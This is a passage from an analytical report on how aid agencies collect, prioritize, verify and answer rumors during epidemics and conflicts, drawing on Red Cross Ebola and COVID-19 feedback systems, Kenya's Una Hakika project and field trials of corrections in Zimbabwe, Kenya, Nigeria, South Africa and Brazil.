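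Topic codes are broad, so every three days data managers read the new rumors and grouped them by what people believed. For example, one contributor might report that imported masks carry the virus, and another that a neighbor fell ill after wearing one. Both reports might be coded as "modes of transmission", and both would support the belief that "COVID is spreading through contaminated masks". Over six months, the data managers grouped 1,757 submissions into 20 beliefs under seven themes. That is few enough for a working group of officials and aid agencies to discuss at a weekly meeting.

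Fluck wants the analyst to do all the labeling, so that collectors can concentrate on the conversation. The Red Cross split the job between volunteers, who wrote each comment in one of five sections of a paper form (statements, questions, suggestions, appreciation and other), and data staff, who typed the comments into a spreadsheet and chose more detailed codes from drop-down menus. The volunteers, the IFRC and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took several months to agree on the codes.

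Recording suggestions as well as rumors proved important. About 7,100 comments expressed suspicion of the Ebola vaccine, but about 14,100 were requests to vaccinate more people. At the time, responders offered the vaccine only to patients' contacts and the contacts of those contacts, which looked like favoritism to everyone else. If the volunteers had recorded only false claims, responders would have learned that people feared the vaccine but missed the larger number who wanted it. Responders later widened eligibility, partly because of these comments.

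Two people can read the same remark differently. "Why are the hospitals being guarded by armed men?" could be a question about security or an accusation. In Congo, CDC coders reviewed every label and senior coders looked again at 20% of them, and the teams settled disagreements on a weekly call. In Côte d'Ivoire, data managers also checked all the coding. But a reviewer who can see the first person's label may simply go along with it. A stricter test is to have two people label the same comments separately and measure how often they agree, allowing for luck. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

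κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 comments into questions and accusations and agree on 80. If each coder uses the two labels equally often, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, well below the raw agreement of 0.8. Neither team published such a figure, so it's hard to tell how much of a small change in the totals came from inconsistent coding.

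The last step is usually a dashboard, a page of charts that updates as new data arrives. The dashboard in Côte d'Ivoire showed rumors by district, topic, belief and week. Tibbels and colleagues found that people who see such charts are tempted to treat the numbers as measurements of public opinion, and put a warning against this on every dashboard. People did all of this coding by hand, though software may now be able to do part of it.

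### Deciding which rumor comes first

No team can answer every rumor, so both guides rank them by risk. For Fluck, risk depends on how likely people are to believe a rumor and how much harm it could do. Bugge replaces the likelihood of belief with the likelihood of harm. This is a better test because people can believe a rumor without acting on it, like the well-educated Congolese who thought Ebola was a plot but still supported medical care.

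Bugge's questions about severity include whether the rumor could injure someone, keep people away from a service, start a fight or put a particular group in danger. To judge likelihood, staff ask whether any of the harm has already occurred, how people have reacted to similar rumors, and whether they tend to believe the source. Staff give each factor one of three grades, then use a nine-square grid to combine the two grades into a low, medium or high risk.

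The Ivorian team used its own five questions. Four were about whether the belief could hurt people physically, keep them from health services, reduce their trust in health workers or stigmatize the sick. The other was whether someone had checked the rumor and found it false. Applied strictly, that question would rule out true rumors, including the one about the Greek police fee. It also requires teams to check rumors before ranking them. Bugge puts ranking first, which makes more sense when checking is the slowest part of the job.

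How much weight to give the number of people repeating a rumor is less clear. The Ivorian working group prioritized rumors that came in repeatedly. Fluck thinks this is a mistake, because one person can do great harm at the right moment. In Greece, a single refugee announcing that the Bulgarian border was open could have been enough to send hundreds of people running for it. Bugge warns readers not to be swayed by how widespread a rumor is, yet lists this among the questions about likelihood. The count probably helps staff judge likelihood, as long as they remember that it also depends on how many volunteers were out that week, but it doesn't help them judge severity.

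Suppose an agency in a town near a front line hears three rumors in one afternoon: that a drink on sale in the market cures cholera, that armed men will attack the road to the hospital the next morning, and a complaint that aid staff left a neighborhood off the food list. Bugge's grid gives colors, but the comparison is easier to follow if staff score each of the two factors from 1 to 3 and multiply the scores.

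| Rumor | Severity | Likelihood of harm | Score | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed men will attack the hospital road | 3 | 3 | 9 | Patients could die on the road or for lack of treatment, and drivers are already turning back |
| A market drink cures cholera | 3 | 2 | 6 | Patients who rely on it could die, but most still go to the clinic |
| Aid staff left a neighborhood off the list | 2 | 3 | 6 | Residents plan a protest, but they have food for the week |

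The rumor of gunfire on the road to the hospital takes priority because people will decide tonight whether to travel. If it's true, some will drive into gunfire, and if it's false, sick people will stay home needlessly. Staff should therefore share what they know before they finish checking.

The other two rumors tie at 6, so staff have to look beyond the score. The cure rumor should come second because severe cholera can kill within hours, while staff can still correct the food list tomorrow. But if a five-minute call to the registration officer would settle the food list complaint, someone should make the call right away, since the ranking is meant to allocate scarce time and the call takes very little.

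These scores could easily change. If everyone in the neighborhood missing from the list belongs to one ethnic group and the families on the list belong to another, the complaint could lead to violence, and its severity would rise to 3. For reasons like this, Bugge recommends repeating the assessment for different groups of people. If residents say that staff demanded money or sex for a place on the list, the complaint doesn't belong in the ranking. Fluck says that in such cases the collector should take the person directly to a service that can help, without pressing for details, and staff should keep the matter confidential.

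### Checking a claim

Staff usually check a rumor by asking someone who would know. Bugge advises them to first explain that they are checking a rumor that may be untrue, so that they don't spread it themselves. They then ask which parts are true, how the source knows, and whether any document supports it, and they repeat the answer back to make sure they understood it. Bugge wants at least three sources who are independent of one another, while Fluck's minimum is two.

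A doctor is an obvious person to ask about the cholera drink. Getting a clear answer about an agency's own work can be harder. Fluck finds that press officers mostly prepare general statements for foreign audiences and may not know the local details people are asking about. The staff who run a service know these details but may be nervous about talking to anything that looks like a news outlet, so Fluck advises getting to know them beforehand. In Greece, Internews employed liaison officers whose main job was to stay in touch with the authorities and explain complicated asylum rules in plain language.

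Staff also have to be prepared for a rumor to be true. In March 2017 an information center for displaced people in Iraq took a call about problems with food distribution in a camp where residents were threatening to protest. The organization responsible investigated and found that one of its partners was handling the distribution badly. In cases like this the organization knows the most about the problem but also has the most reason to hide it, so its denial shouldn't be enough to close the matter.

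### When the only witnesses are fighting

Sometimes a single visit is enough to check a rumor. After a skirmish in South Sudan, word spread that a wounded man had died and that his side had to avenge him. Because a team from the peacekeeping charity Nonviolent Peaceforce could get to the hospital, it was able to confirm that he was alive and tell the people in the camp, which calmed things down.

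Neither guide includes much about places that no neutral person can enter, but their general advice offers a start. Breaking the claim into parts helps. "Armed men will attack the hospital road tomorrow" contains a prediction, which nobody can verify, but people may have seen related events. Drivers who used the road in the morning and families who have just fled the villages along it may know whether armed men have been there today or whether anyone has fired at a vehicle. Hospital staff can say whether wounded people have arrived. Photographs and videos may also help, although they need checks of their own.

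Local volunteers can sometimes check rumors themselves. In Kenya's Tana Delta, where rumors had contributed to massacres between ethnic groups, a project called Una Hakika ("Are you sure?") trained nearly 200 people in 16 villages to investigate rumors or phone someone nearby. In Myanmar, a committee in the town of Lashio looked into a Facebook story claiming that police had found a large number of swords in a mosque in Yangon, hundreds of miles away. The committee traced the story to a man in Jakarta, who deleted the photo and apologized.

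Whether sources are independent matters more than how many there are. Suppose, for example, that a witness would report an attack 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the odds start out even, one report raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and a second raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second person only heard about the attack from the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many others repeat the story.

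The same reasoning helps with statements from the armies. If a commander would deny an attack whether or not it took place, his denial gives no information. If he admits that his own men fired on an ambulance, that is strong evidence, because he had good reason to keep quiet. But armed groups sometimes claim attacks they didn't carry out, to look powerful, so fact-checkers need to ask what the speaker stands to gain. Agreement between two enemies is also useful evidence, unless both benefit from keeping civilians off the road.

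Checking will often fail to establish whether a rumor is true. Bugge's sample rumor log has only two entries for the outcome of a check, "true" and "untrue". In a war, it also needs an entry for "unconfirmed" and the time of the last check. People in the town can then hear that two drivers got through safely before noon and that there has been no news since, and make up their own minds.

Some checks are too dangerous to make. A phone call from an aid agency could get a villager near the front line into serious trouble. Fluck warns that in armed conflict people can become targets simply for taking part in an interview. If checking a claim would put the only remaining witness at risk, staff should leave it unconfirmed.

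### What the systems miss

Private messaging groups are a problem for all four systems, especially for one that depends on keyword searches. Staff see what circulates in a group only if a member passes it on. In Lebanon, UNHCR set up Facebook groups for refugees to run themselves, and by 2017 these had more than 100,000 members. Members correct one another's rumors and ask the agency when they can't. This works for groups that refugees expect UNHCR to read, but they presumably say other things elsewhere.

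Monitors can't see everything on public platforms either. The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance can't reliably tell where posts on X come from, so it may not know which country a rumor is circulating in. On February 24, 2026, Meta stopped reporting how many people on Facebook had reacted to web articles, so a sudden fall in recorded reactions after that date doesn't show that people lost interest. The alliance's mpox search found only nine TikTok items in two months. But the same report mentions more than 400 TikTok videos about another rumor in a single Congolese city, so the tool may be bad at searching TikTok.

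Language is a less obvious gap. Aid workers in Bangladesh used to point out that the Rohingya language overlaps by 70% with the local dialect, Chittagonian. Fluck notes that even on that estimate, refugees would miss 30% of what a Chittagonian speaker said, and for some the share was as high as 60%. In Greece, a Congolese man told Internews that nobody heard people like him because they didn't speak English, Arabic or Farsi. In Congo, the Red Cross volunteers paraphrased what people said, and others then translated the notes, sometimes twice, before a reviewer read them. The alliance used Google Translate for comments in Malagasy. Jokes and veiled threats may well be lost in such paraphrasing and translation.

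Many people are afraid to speak. At one point most Rohingya refugees couldn't legally register a SIM card, and some agencies argued against mentioning phones at all in case it endangered the refugees. Using a text line like Dey Say's would have revealed that they had phones. Collecting rumors anonymously reduces the danger but makes it harder to reply. Fluck wants staff to answer individual questions within 24 hours, which requires a phone number or an address, but she also advises collecting as few personal details as possible. In a war, it is probably better to give up individual replies.

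Complaints can also disappear inside an agency. In one Greek camp, every report on conditions went through the camp manager, and complaints about how the camp was run got no further because they would have embarrassed the management. Brandt (2021) found that local staff in the West African Ebola response were likely to deal with rumors informally. This often helps the person who asked, but the rumor is never logged, so nobody notices if the same question comes up in ten villages.

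The comments that arrive are not a representative sample. In Côte d'Ivoire, contributors lost interest over the months, and by the end a few of them were sending in most of the rumors. In Congo, 78% of the comments came from four health zones. Earle-Richardson and colleagues report that this kind of feedback is more negative than surveys of the same areas. The share of comments that were about the response also rose when Ebola cases increased, presumably because responders were more active in the affected communities. A rise in complaints about vaccination teams might therefore mean that the teams had become less popular, or only that more teams were working.

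Finally, checking is slow. A community member in China told the IFRC that a rumor takes a moment to spread and a lifetime to refute. Most delays have ordinary causes. In Côte d'Ivoire, hotline operators couldn't keep up with incoming rumors because they had other duties and too few computers. Agencies may insist on sending questions to a press office. When answers go out in a weekly newsletter, one that took an hour to find can wait up to seven days to be published.

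A rumor has been spreading across Congo that strangers can make a man's genitals shrink or vanish by touching him. Faster checking would not have helped, because everyone who monitors rumors there already knew it was false. The WHO's team in the country documented it in October 2025, after a mob in the northeast lynched health workers and burned their bodies. In January 2026 it reappeared in the city of Kindu, where at least one person died, and by March it had reached the mining towns around Kolwezi, where people were avoiding handshakes.

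## How aid programs answer rumors

Knowing that the handshake rumor was false didn't stop it from spreading. Once staff know whether a rumor is true, they have to decide whether to reply, what to say and who should say it. They often reply with information, but if the rumor has exposed a real fault in the aid, fixing it is the better reply.

### Deciding whether to reply

Answering a rumor may spread it to people who hadn't heard it. But *Rooted in resilience* (2026), a chapter of the IFRC's latest World Disasters Report, argues that people can take silence for indifference or weakness.

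The Spanish Red Cross faced this choice on a large scale after the Valencia floods of October 2024. Mentions of it on social media rose by 5,000% in November and December, and about three quarters were negative. The organization stopped posting about other subjects and trained a team of 30 to monitor posts around the clock. The team replied to the false posts that had the most interactions, and when that wasn't enough, it asked fact-checking sites to investigate the claims and linked to their findings. Accusations about money took longer to answer, so some kept spreading. Choosing posts by interactions avoids drawing attention to claims that few people have seen, but it also means that staff reply after many people have seen the post.

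Staff then have to decide whether to repeat the claim. Brandt, Katalenich and Seal (2021), in *Qualitative Review of Organizational Responses to Rumors*, interviewed 20 international and 14 local staff who had worked on the 2014 to 2016 Ebola response in Liberia, Sierra Leone or both. One recalled that colleagues took great care not to repeat a rumor, even to deny it, and gave only the accurate information. Under this rule, a radio presenter would explain how a burial team works without mentioning the rumor that it steals organs.

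However, listeners who have heard the rumor may not realize the explanation is a reply to it. The rule is also hard to follow on phone-in programs, where callers raise the rumor themselves. Yet the responders generally thought interactive programs were the most effective use of mass media, because people could ask about what worried them.

### Who speaks, and what they admit

Most responders wanted a trusted local person to deliver the answer, but finding out who that is takes some work. In some chiefdoms of Sierra Leone, people respected the paramount chief, and outsiders could do little without him. In others, people thought he owed his position to family connections and didn't trust him. *Biological Risks to Public Health* (Dickmann, Bhatiasevi and colleagues, 2016) reports a related warning from social scientists that agencies working only through chiefs reinforce the official hierarchy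 and overlook midwives and faith healers, whom people may listen to more.

Aid agencies can't always choose who answers rumors. In the Ebola zone, even a local employee of a business-development project often had to answer questions about them. Brandt and colleagues suggest preparing all staff for this and giving them a place to send the questions.

A message can fail because of its wording even when the right person delivers it. Feedback from Congo in 2018 and 2019 revealed messages that were too vague or technical, and local-language translations that were wrong or missing, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Community first*. In Sierra Leone, one community believed that a crashed "witchcraft plane" was causing the Ebola deaths. A local responder said his team told people that medics used the name Ebola for what the community called a plane crash, then moved on to what everyone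 should do about it. This won cooperation without an argument, but the agency was endorsing a belief it thought false, which could cause trouble if the belief later led people to avoid treatment.

When a rumor is partly true, the responders mostly recommended admitting the true part. For example, some people were making money from the Ebola response, and denying it made the speaker less credible on everything else. Residents also had good reason to dislike having chlorine sprayed around them. One international worker had told them that spraying was the protocol and that Ebola was the greater danger. The worker said later guidelines dropped the spraying because airborne chlorine doesn't kill the virus and can damage the lungs.

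Agencies also have to say when they don't know. In the IFRC's chapter, two staff members of the charity BBC Media Action advise explaining what is still unknown, since later corrections damage credibility. *Finding the truth during conflict rumour verification in practice* (2020), from the Sentinel Project, a Canadian organization that works to prevent mass atrocities, describes labeling unsettled rumors "probably true" or "probably false", based partly on plausibility and precedent. It also describes asking local figures to explain the ambiguous ones. People learn more from these labels than from "unconfirmed". But plausibility misled the aid workers in Greece who dismissed the police fee, so staff should probably give their reasons along with the label.

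### Fixing what the rumor exposed

In Sierra Leone, many people believed that health workers were spreading Ebola. Of the nine responders who discussed this rumor with Brandt and colleagues, five thought there was some truth in it. Other researchers have documented infections inside health facilities. "You can't message your way out of something like that," one responder said. The main response was to improve infection control.

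Organizations answered other rumors by letting people see for themselves. After hearing a rumor that burial teams had removed the bodies and filled the body bags with rocks, one organization added a clear panel to the bags so that families could see the dead person's face. Treatment centers began letting relatives see patients from a distance, and one responder thought this built more trust than communication did.

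Much of this response came late. A responder in Liberia first heard rumors about Ebola in May or June 2014 and remembered people in the ministry and in technical meetings laughing them off. The responder said nobody understood how much the rumors would keep people from care until after the epidemic had peaked. Only 13 of the 34 responders described a formal system for collecting rumors, and several did not know that national systems existed.

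These accounts are professionals' memories, recorded about four years after the epidemic ended. Brandt and colleagues recruited participants partly through the lead author's contacts, and staff of large international charities are overrepresented. None of the 34 took part as an ordinary resident deciding whether to believe an answer to a rumor.

Dickmann and colleagues summarize an October 2015 conference in Rabat where the Red Cross federation (IFRC) said it had moved from fighting misinformation to treating rumors as signs of where it needed to work more closely with people. Social scientists there argued that confronting rumors with "the truth" fails when health workers and residents fear different things. Health workers talked about hygiene, while many residents were more afraid of being buried without the proper rites.

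WHO staff at the same conference described three phases of their messages in Liberia during 2014. WHO first announced that Ebola kills and has no cure, and sick people stayed at home. It then told people that the symptoms were treatable and gave them a hotline to call for transport. Demand quickly exceeded what the response could provide, and people lost confidence in it. WHO did not rely mainly on community meetings and local influencers until the third phase. The second message was more accurate than the first and seems to have persuaded people, but it did damage because there weren't enough services to meet the demand.

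### What changed in Congo

The Red Cross applied this approach on a much larger scale in eastern Congo between 2018 and 2020. Burials were an urgent problem because the bodies of people who die of Ebola are particularly infectious (*Performance of a safe and dignified burial intervention during an Ebola epidemic*). Trained teams therefore had to take over a ceremony that families normally conduct. *Bringing community perspectives to decision-making in the Ebola response* (Baggio, Camara and Prue, 2019) describes several early changes that followed from feedback, and Earle-Richardson and colleagues later examined whether the comments changed too.

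| What people told volunteers | What responders changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Burial teams shut families out | Relatives could put on protective gear and join the team | Fewer people raised concerns, according to Baggio and colleagues |
| The bags hold rocks, and someone has sold the organs | The Red Cross bought transparent bags | Claims of theft and mutilation fell in all four zones studied |
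| Patients who enter a treatment center always die, or staff kill them | Centers offered guided tours, and survivors spoke about their care | Distrust showed no clear trend |
| It is unfair to vaccinate only some people | Responders widened eligibility in June 2019 | Vaccinations in Beni rose sharply, and requests to expand the program fell slightly |

Responders also hired more local health staff, brought in survivors and traditional healers, and used fewer vehicles to make the operation less conspicuous. Field reports list more than 25 actions that feedback contributed to.

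The fall in stories about stolen bodies is the best sign that a change in practice worked, because these comments didn't rise with Ebola cases, while other comments about the response did. But the evidence is weak. The comments weren't a representative sample, and several of the researchers worked for the organizations that ran the system. If the bags did help, it may be because everyone at a funeral could see through them, while only a few people could tour a treatment center. Many patients also died, which helped sustain the belief that nobody came back.

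Some changes took a long time. Wider vaccination started ten months after volunteers began recording comments in August 2018. The Communication Initiative's *'The Response Is like a Big Ship'* summarizes a study of how decision-makers in Goma and Beni used the feedback. Most had medical or epidemiological training and took feedback more seriously when it was presented as counts rather than quotations. Any new policy needed agreement from many organizations and then retraining in the field, a problem the researchers call "evidentiary inertia". They also found that strong resistance to the response guaranteed leaders' attention, so communities that asked politely may have waited longer than those that refused to cooperate.

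Baggio and colleagues add that other teams tended to see feedback as useful only to communication staff. Mayhew (2021) gives a harsher explanation, that neither the government nor the international agencies were willing to let local people make decisions. Burial rules are a partial counterexample, since responders changed them fairly quickly. According to the Goma and Beni study, feedback was more likely to lead to action when the head of the relevant team had helped write the recommendation, which suggests that it matters who attends when staff present the comments.

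### From Ebola to COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached Africa, the Red Cross reused its forms, log sheets and coding list from Congo. *Using Community Feedback to Guide the COVID-19 Response in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Erlach, Nichol and colleagues, 2021) reports that 40 of the region's national societies had shared feedback by December 2020. Between January and October, 25 countries sent more than 110,000 comments, but 83% of them came from Congo, where the system already existed.

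The IFRC's regional office turned the most common questions into fact sheets and short videos for volunteers. Where people distrusted the government, national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies looked for other people to deliver the information. In Burundi, volunteers briefed community leaders, who passed it on.

Some comments again led to practical help. Many people said they couldn't wash their hands because they had no water or soap. The Ebola volunteers in Congo had already recorded about 15,200 requests for handwashing stations. The Cameroon Red Cross raised the problem with the national response, and at-risk communities got two boreholes and some water tanks. In Botswana and Congo, volunteers helped residents build washing stations from poles and plastic containers. When people in South Sudan complained that police ignored the rules, the Red Cross raised this with the police and gave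 them masks. But Erlach and colleagues acknowledge that agencies often still used feedback only to adjust their messages.

An agency can also remove the cause of a rumor before it starts. At every distribution, the Yemen Red Crescent displays banners stating who qualifies for aid, which items they will receive and how much of each. People who feel left out can complain at a booth on site. In Allport and Postman's terms, this reduces ambiguity about a subject that is important to people. The Yemen Red Crescent believes the banners have improved its reputation, but it gives no figures.

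### Una Hakika in Kenya's Tana Delta

In a conflict between communities, a rumor is often about what the neighbors have done or are planning, and an aid agency may have nothing to fix. A true answer can be as dangerous as a false rumor. Between August 2012 and January 2013, massacres between the Orma, mainly herders, and the Pokomo, mainly farmers, killed an estimated 170 people in the Tana Delta. In response, the Sentinel Project launched Una Hakika there in October 2013.

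*Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-year pilot in which residents reported rumors by free text message, by phone or through a trained volunteer. Staff ranked the rumors mainly by their relevance to violence and, where they could, checked them with several sources, such as the police or nearby volunteers. They usually replied through the channel the resident had used, but they might ask a religious or community leader to speak about an inflammatory rumor. The project gained 1,591 subscribers and carried out 369 investigations.

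Staff took particular care with violent incidents that turned out to be real. They sometimes delayed their reply briefly to let tempers cool and to consult local leaders. They also added context, because a fight between two people could be retold as a battle between communities by the time distant villages heard of it. They replied only where people had reported the rumor. If people in village A asked whether someone had attacked village B, staff sent the answer to subscribers in A but not to those in village C, who may not have heard the rumor and might remember only the alarming half of the message.

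In August 2015 a fisherman disappeared, and Una Hakika received reports from ten villages over five days. The news reached Kipao, an Orma village, a day later than it reached neighboring Ngao, a Pokomo village, probably because the two are rivals and exchange little information. The man turned out to be dead, with signs of violence, so Una Hakika couldn't reassure people that the rumor was false. The authorities used the service to share what they knew and call for calm.

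Boyd and colleagues surveyed the same 12 villages in January 2014 and September 2015. In the second survey, residents said news from neighboring villages and the county reached them three to four days sooner. More of them tried to check doubtful information, and trust between ethnic groups had grown. About 10% named Una Hakika as the source they trusted most, behind only radio (31%) and television (12%). Violence between the Orma and Pokomo had also declined.

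It is hard to say how much of this the project caused, because there were no comparison villages. In some places, respondents had volunteered at meetings called by the chief, and the first survey was also used to recruit subscribers. The government had sent in a large security force in September 2012, and time had passed since the massacres. Boyd and colleagues warn against assuming that the project caused the changes, although they also call the pilot an "impact success".

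The Sentinel Project's *The practice of dispelling rumours in Tana Delta* (2015) points out that killings in the summer of 2015 happened in the southern part of the delta, outside the service area. Comparing the two areas doesn't show whether the service prevented violence, because staff had identified the southern part as high risk in November 2014 and it was probably more dangerous to begin with.

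### Neutrality and retaliation

Subscribers who answered a text-message survey in April 2015 rated Una Hakika about 8 out of 10 overall. Its lowest score, 7.43, was for neutrality. Only 28% of subscribers replied, and those who distrusted the project most may have ignored the survey.

Staying neutral was difficult partly because villages used rumors against each other. In June 2014, someone in Ngao reported that trucks were delivering weapons to Kipao. The only evidence was tire tracks in an area that vehicles regularly used. In March 2015, rumors that strangers were planting bombs near Ngao led the government to set up a police camp there. Someone in Kipao then reported that the government was working with Ngao. Boyd and colleagues advise investigating even reports that look tactical, because they may reflect real fear and occasionally a real plan. Residents seemed calmer when they saw staff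 looking into a report.

The Somali militant group al-Shabaab added to the problem by urging Muslims on the coast to be hostile to Christians, and the security forces added to it by issuing unclear or contradictory statements about who had carried out attacks. A neutral organization can still tell people whether a road is open or a missing man is alive. It takes a much bigger risk if it says who is lying, and civilians often don't need to know that to stay safe.

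People who help collect or answer rumors can become targets themselves. When gunmen attacked the Gamba police station in July 2014, killing 11 people, residents told Una Hakika several hours before they told the authorities, and its staff alerted the security forces. Alerting them was surely right, but an armed group could conclude that everyone who texts the project is an informer. The project removed names from its data and stored it in the United States, where people in Kenya could not easily get it. But it also let participating communities see the reports, and people in a small village may be able to guess who sent one. The IFRC warns of retaliation by authorities and political factions, and questions whether agencies should ask residents to act as monitors without clear safeguards.

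Aid workers can also suffer for something another organization did. During protests in Ecuador in 2019, a video showed police equipment being handed out from an ambulance. It wasn't a Red Cross vehicle, but protesters stopped Red Cross ambulances to search them, and people threw rocks at four that were clearly marked. Before the next large protests, in 2022, the Ecuadorian Red Cross talked to all the organizations involved. It also publicized how to recognize its ambulances, including in Kichwa, an Indigenous language.

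### What programs measure

Most programs report activity, such as rumors answered, comments recorded or leaders trained. In Kyrgyzstan, Red Crescent volunteers worked with 337 religious leaders in 2025 to encourage childhood vaccination. The IFRC's health manager for Central Asia calls the approach effective, but cites the number of leaders rather than how many parents changed their minds. In 2024, *Learnings from the Sentinel Project*, published by CHIC, a program that funds humanitarian innovation, listed the capacity for robust evaluation among the field's remaining needs.

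Violence is especially hard to measure because serious attacks are rare. Suppose each of 12 villages independently has a 1 in 12 chance of an attack in any given year. The chance that no village is attacked that year is (11/12)¹², or about 35%, even if nobody answers any rumors. A year without attacks in the pilot villages would therefore be weak evidence that the program worked. A project could learn more by starting in a randomly chosen half of the villages and surveying every village before expanding to the rest, but it would still need many more than 12 villages to detect a fall in killings.

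Changes in behavior are easier to detect. *One Health preparedness for Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* cites figures from two health areas in Ituri, in eastern Congo, where community health workers referred 6,711 people to a treatment center and 73.1% of them arrived. A program that answered a rumor about such a center could check whether the share of referred people who arrived then rose more than in areas where staff had not yet given the answer.

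## What trials of corrections and advance warnings found

Measuring the effect of a correction requires comparing people who received it with similar people who didn't. Researchers did this in Zimbabwe early in the COVID-19 pandemic without denying anyone the correction. Every subscriber to a WhatsApp newsletter got the same messages, but about half got each message five days after the others.

### Messages from a trusted source in Zimbabwe

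Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, worked with Internews and with Kubatana, a Zimbabwean civil society organization that had about 27,000 subscribers on WhatsApp. In the first week, Kubatana sent a message explaining how COVID-19 spread and why people should keep their distance. In the second, it sent one rebutting a story about fake cures. Each week the researchers chose at random which subscriber lists got the message on Monday and which got it on Saturday. Kubatana surveyed everyone on the Thursday in between.

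Subscribers who had already received the message scored about 7 percentage points higher on the factual questions. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Few people will admit to breaking a lockdown, so the researchers used a list experiment. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities. Others saw the same four plus a fifth, visiting friends or family outside the home. Everyone reported only how many of the activities they had done in the past three days, so nobody had to admit to a visit. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who had visited friends or family. If the averages were 2 for the short list and 2.37 for the long one, for example, that share would be 37%.

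That was the estimated share among subscribers still waiting for the message. Among those who had received it, the estimate was 7%. A fall of 30 points after one or two text messages would be remarkable, but the estimate is very uncertain. Only 2% of subscribers answered the survey in the first week and 1% in the second, for a total of 868 replies. The list experiment divided them into four groups (early or late message, short or long list). With about 217 people in each group, and assuming that the number of activities had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is roughly 27 points, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about 3 points to more than 50.

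The effect was similar in both weeks, which is also odd, since the second message was about cures, not staying home. People who stop believing in a cure may take more care, but one would expect the message about distancing to have a larger effect. With 283 replies in the second week, the trial could have detected only a large difference between the two.

Bowles and colleagues warn against applying the result to the general public, because the subscribers had chosen to hear from a human rights organization. They also noticed signs of fatigue when Kubatana, which normally sent one message a week, sent three a week for the trial. Four people unsubscribed, which was unusual for the organization, and survey replies fell by half in the second week. An agency that answers every rumor by text may lose readers it later needs to reach with urgent messages.

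### Belief and willingness to share

A larger trial in Kenya and Nigeria found a much smaller effect, on a different outcome. *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) recruited people through Facebook advertisements from February 2021 and paid them about 50 cents in phone credit to complete an automated survey on Messenger. The researchers first tried 40 combinations of treatments on 4,761 people, using an algorithm that made later participants more likely to receive treatments that had worked for similar people. They then tested the most promising treatments on 10,531 new participants.

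Participants saw four posts about COVID-19, two true and two false, and said whether they would share them. After the treatment they saw four more. Those who got no treatment were willing to share 46.6% of the false posts and 67.9% of the true ones. An accuracy prompt, a short message encouraging people to consider whether posts are accurate, lowered the rate for false posts by 2.3 percentage points and had no clear effect on true ones. Facebook's tips for spotting false news lowered the rate for false posts by 2.0 points, and fact-check labels on those posts lowered it by 0.6, but either result could be due to chance.

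The researchers conclude that the prompt worked and the labels didn't, but their results don't rule out that labels work as well as the prompt appeared to. The 95% confidence interval for the labels' effect runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 1.6.

A 2.3-point (about 5%) cut in false sharing is small for one person but could add up along a chain of people. If everyone who received a false post was 5% less likely to pass it on, its expected reach in the tenth round of sharing would be about 40% lower, since 0.95¹⁰ is roughly 0.6. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that everyone sees the prompt every time and never gets used to it.

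Many experiments have shown that fact-checks reduce belief in false stories, but Offer-Westort and colleagues take their own result as evidence that sharing is separate from belief. People may forward a cure they doubt in case it helps someone, or pass on a rumor as a question. Participants were slightly more willing to send false posts privately (41.9%) than to share them on their public timelines (38.7%), while they were more willing to share true posts publicly. The prompt also had a clearer effect on public sharing. People may worry more about their reputation in public, in which case prompts would be less effective in the family and neighborhood groups where many crisis rumors spread.

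All of these figures describe what survey participants said they would do. Most trials of sharing have the same weakness, because researchers can't ethically let participants spread false cures to see what happens.

### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

Most trials test a single message, but in South Africa, researchers and the fact-checking organization Africa Check ran one for six months, with participants recruited through Facebook between October 2020 and September 2021. Every two weeks, Africa Check sent three fact-checks by WhatsApp, mostly about politics and health. Some participants got a one-sentence verdict on each claim with a link to the full article. Others got a four- to eight-minute podcast, and in one version the presenters also talked sympathetically about why worried people fall for false claims. A control group received no fact-checks.

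The researchers tested whether fact-checks could serve as media literacy training by helping people judge claims that Africa Check had never covered. Among the 4,543 people who completed the final survey, those who had received fact-checks and had a financial incentive to read them were slightly better than the control group at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were also slightly more doubtful of well-known conspiracy theories, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

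The financial reason was a monthly quiz on the fact-checks that paid more for correct answers. Participants who got the same fact-checks but were quizzed on popular culture were less attentive and hardly improved. An aid agency usually can't pay people to read its corrections, so it should probably expect results closer to those of the popular culture group.

The one-sentence texts did at least as well as the podcasts, and only the texts improved people's reported beliefs and behavior about COVID-19, including their willingness to be vaccinated and wear masks (0.16 standard deviations). Recipients opened only about 11% of the links, but they could still learn the verdict because it was in the message itself. This format is worth copying wherever mobile data is expensive. Even after six months, though, participants still got their news from the same places and were no more likely to check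 a claim themselves.

### When a correction makes people doubt the truth

Corrections can also do harm. Carey, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks*, studied false beliefs in Brazil about Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects. They began with a face-to-face survey of 1,532 people. More than 63% wrongly believed that genetically modified mosquitoes were spreading the disease, according to Scientific American's *Attempts at Debunking “Fake News” about Epidemics Might Do More Harm*.

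In online experiments in 2017 and 2018, some participants saw a correction based on information from the WHO. The correction didn't reduce the false beliefs it addressed, and it lowered belief in six of nine facts about Zika. Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020) adds that this harm to other beliefs appeared in both years, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

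The researchers suggest that a "tainted truth" effect explains this. Someone told that a familiar claim is false may reasonably wonder what else they have heard is wrong, and if they can't tell which facts are sound, they trust all of them a bit less. A correction about yellow fever worked better, perhaps because Brazilians knew that disease. If familiarity is the reason, corrections will be weakest at the start of an outbreak of a new disease, when people most need them. Neither correction made people more willing to protect themselves or to support mosquito control.

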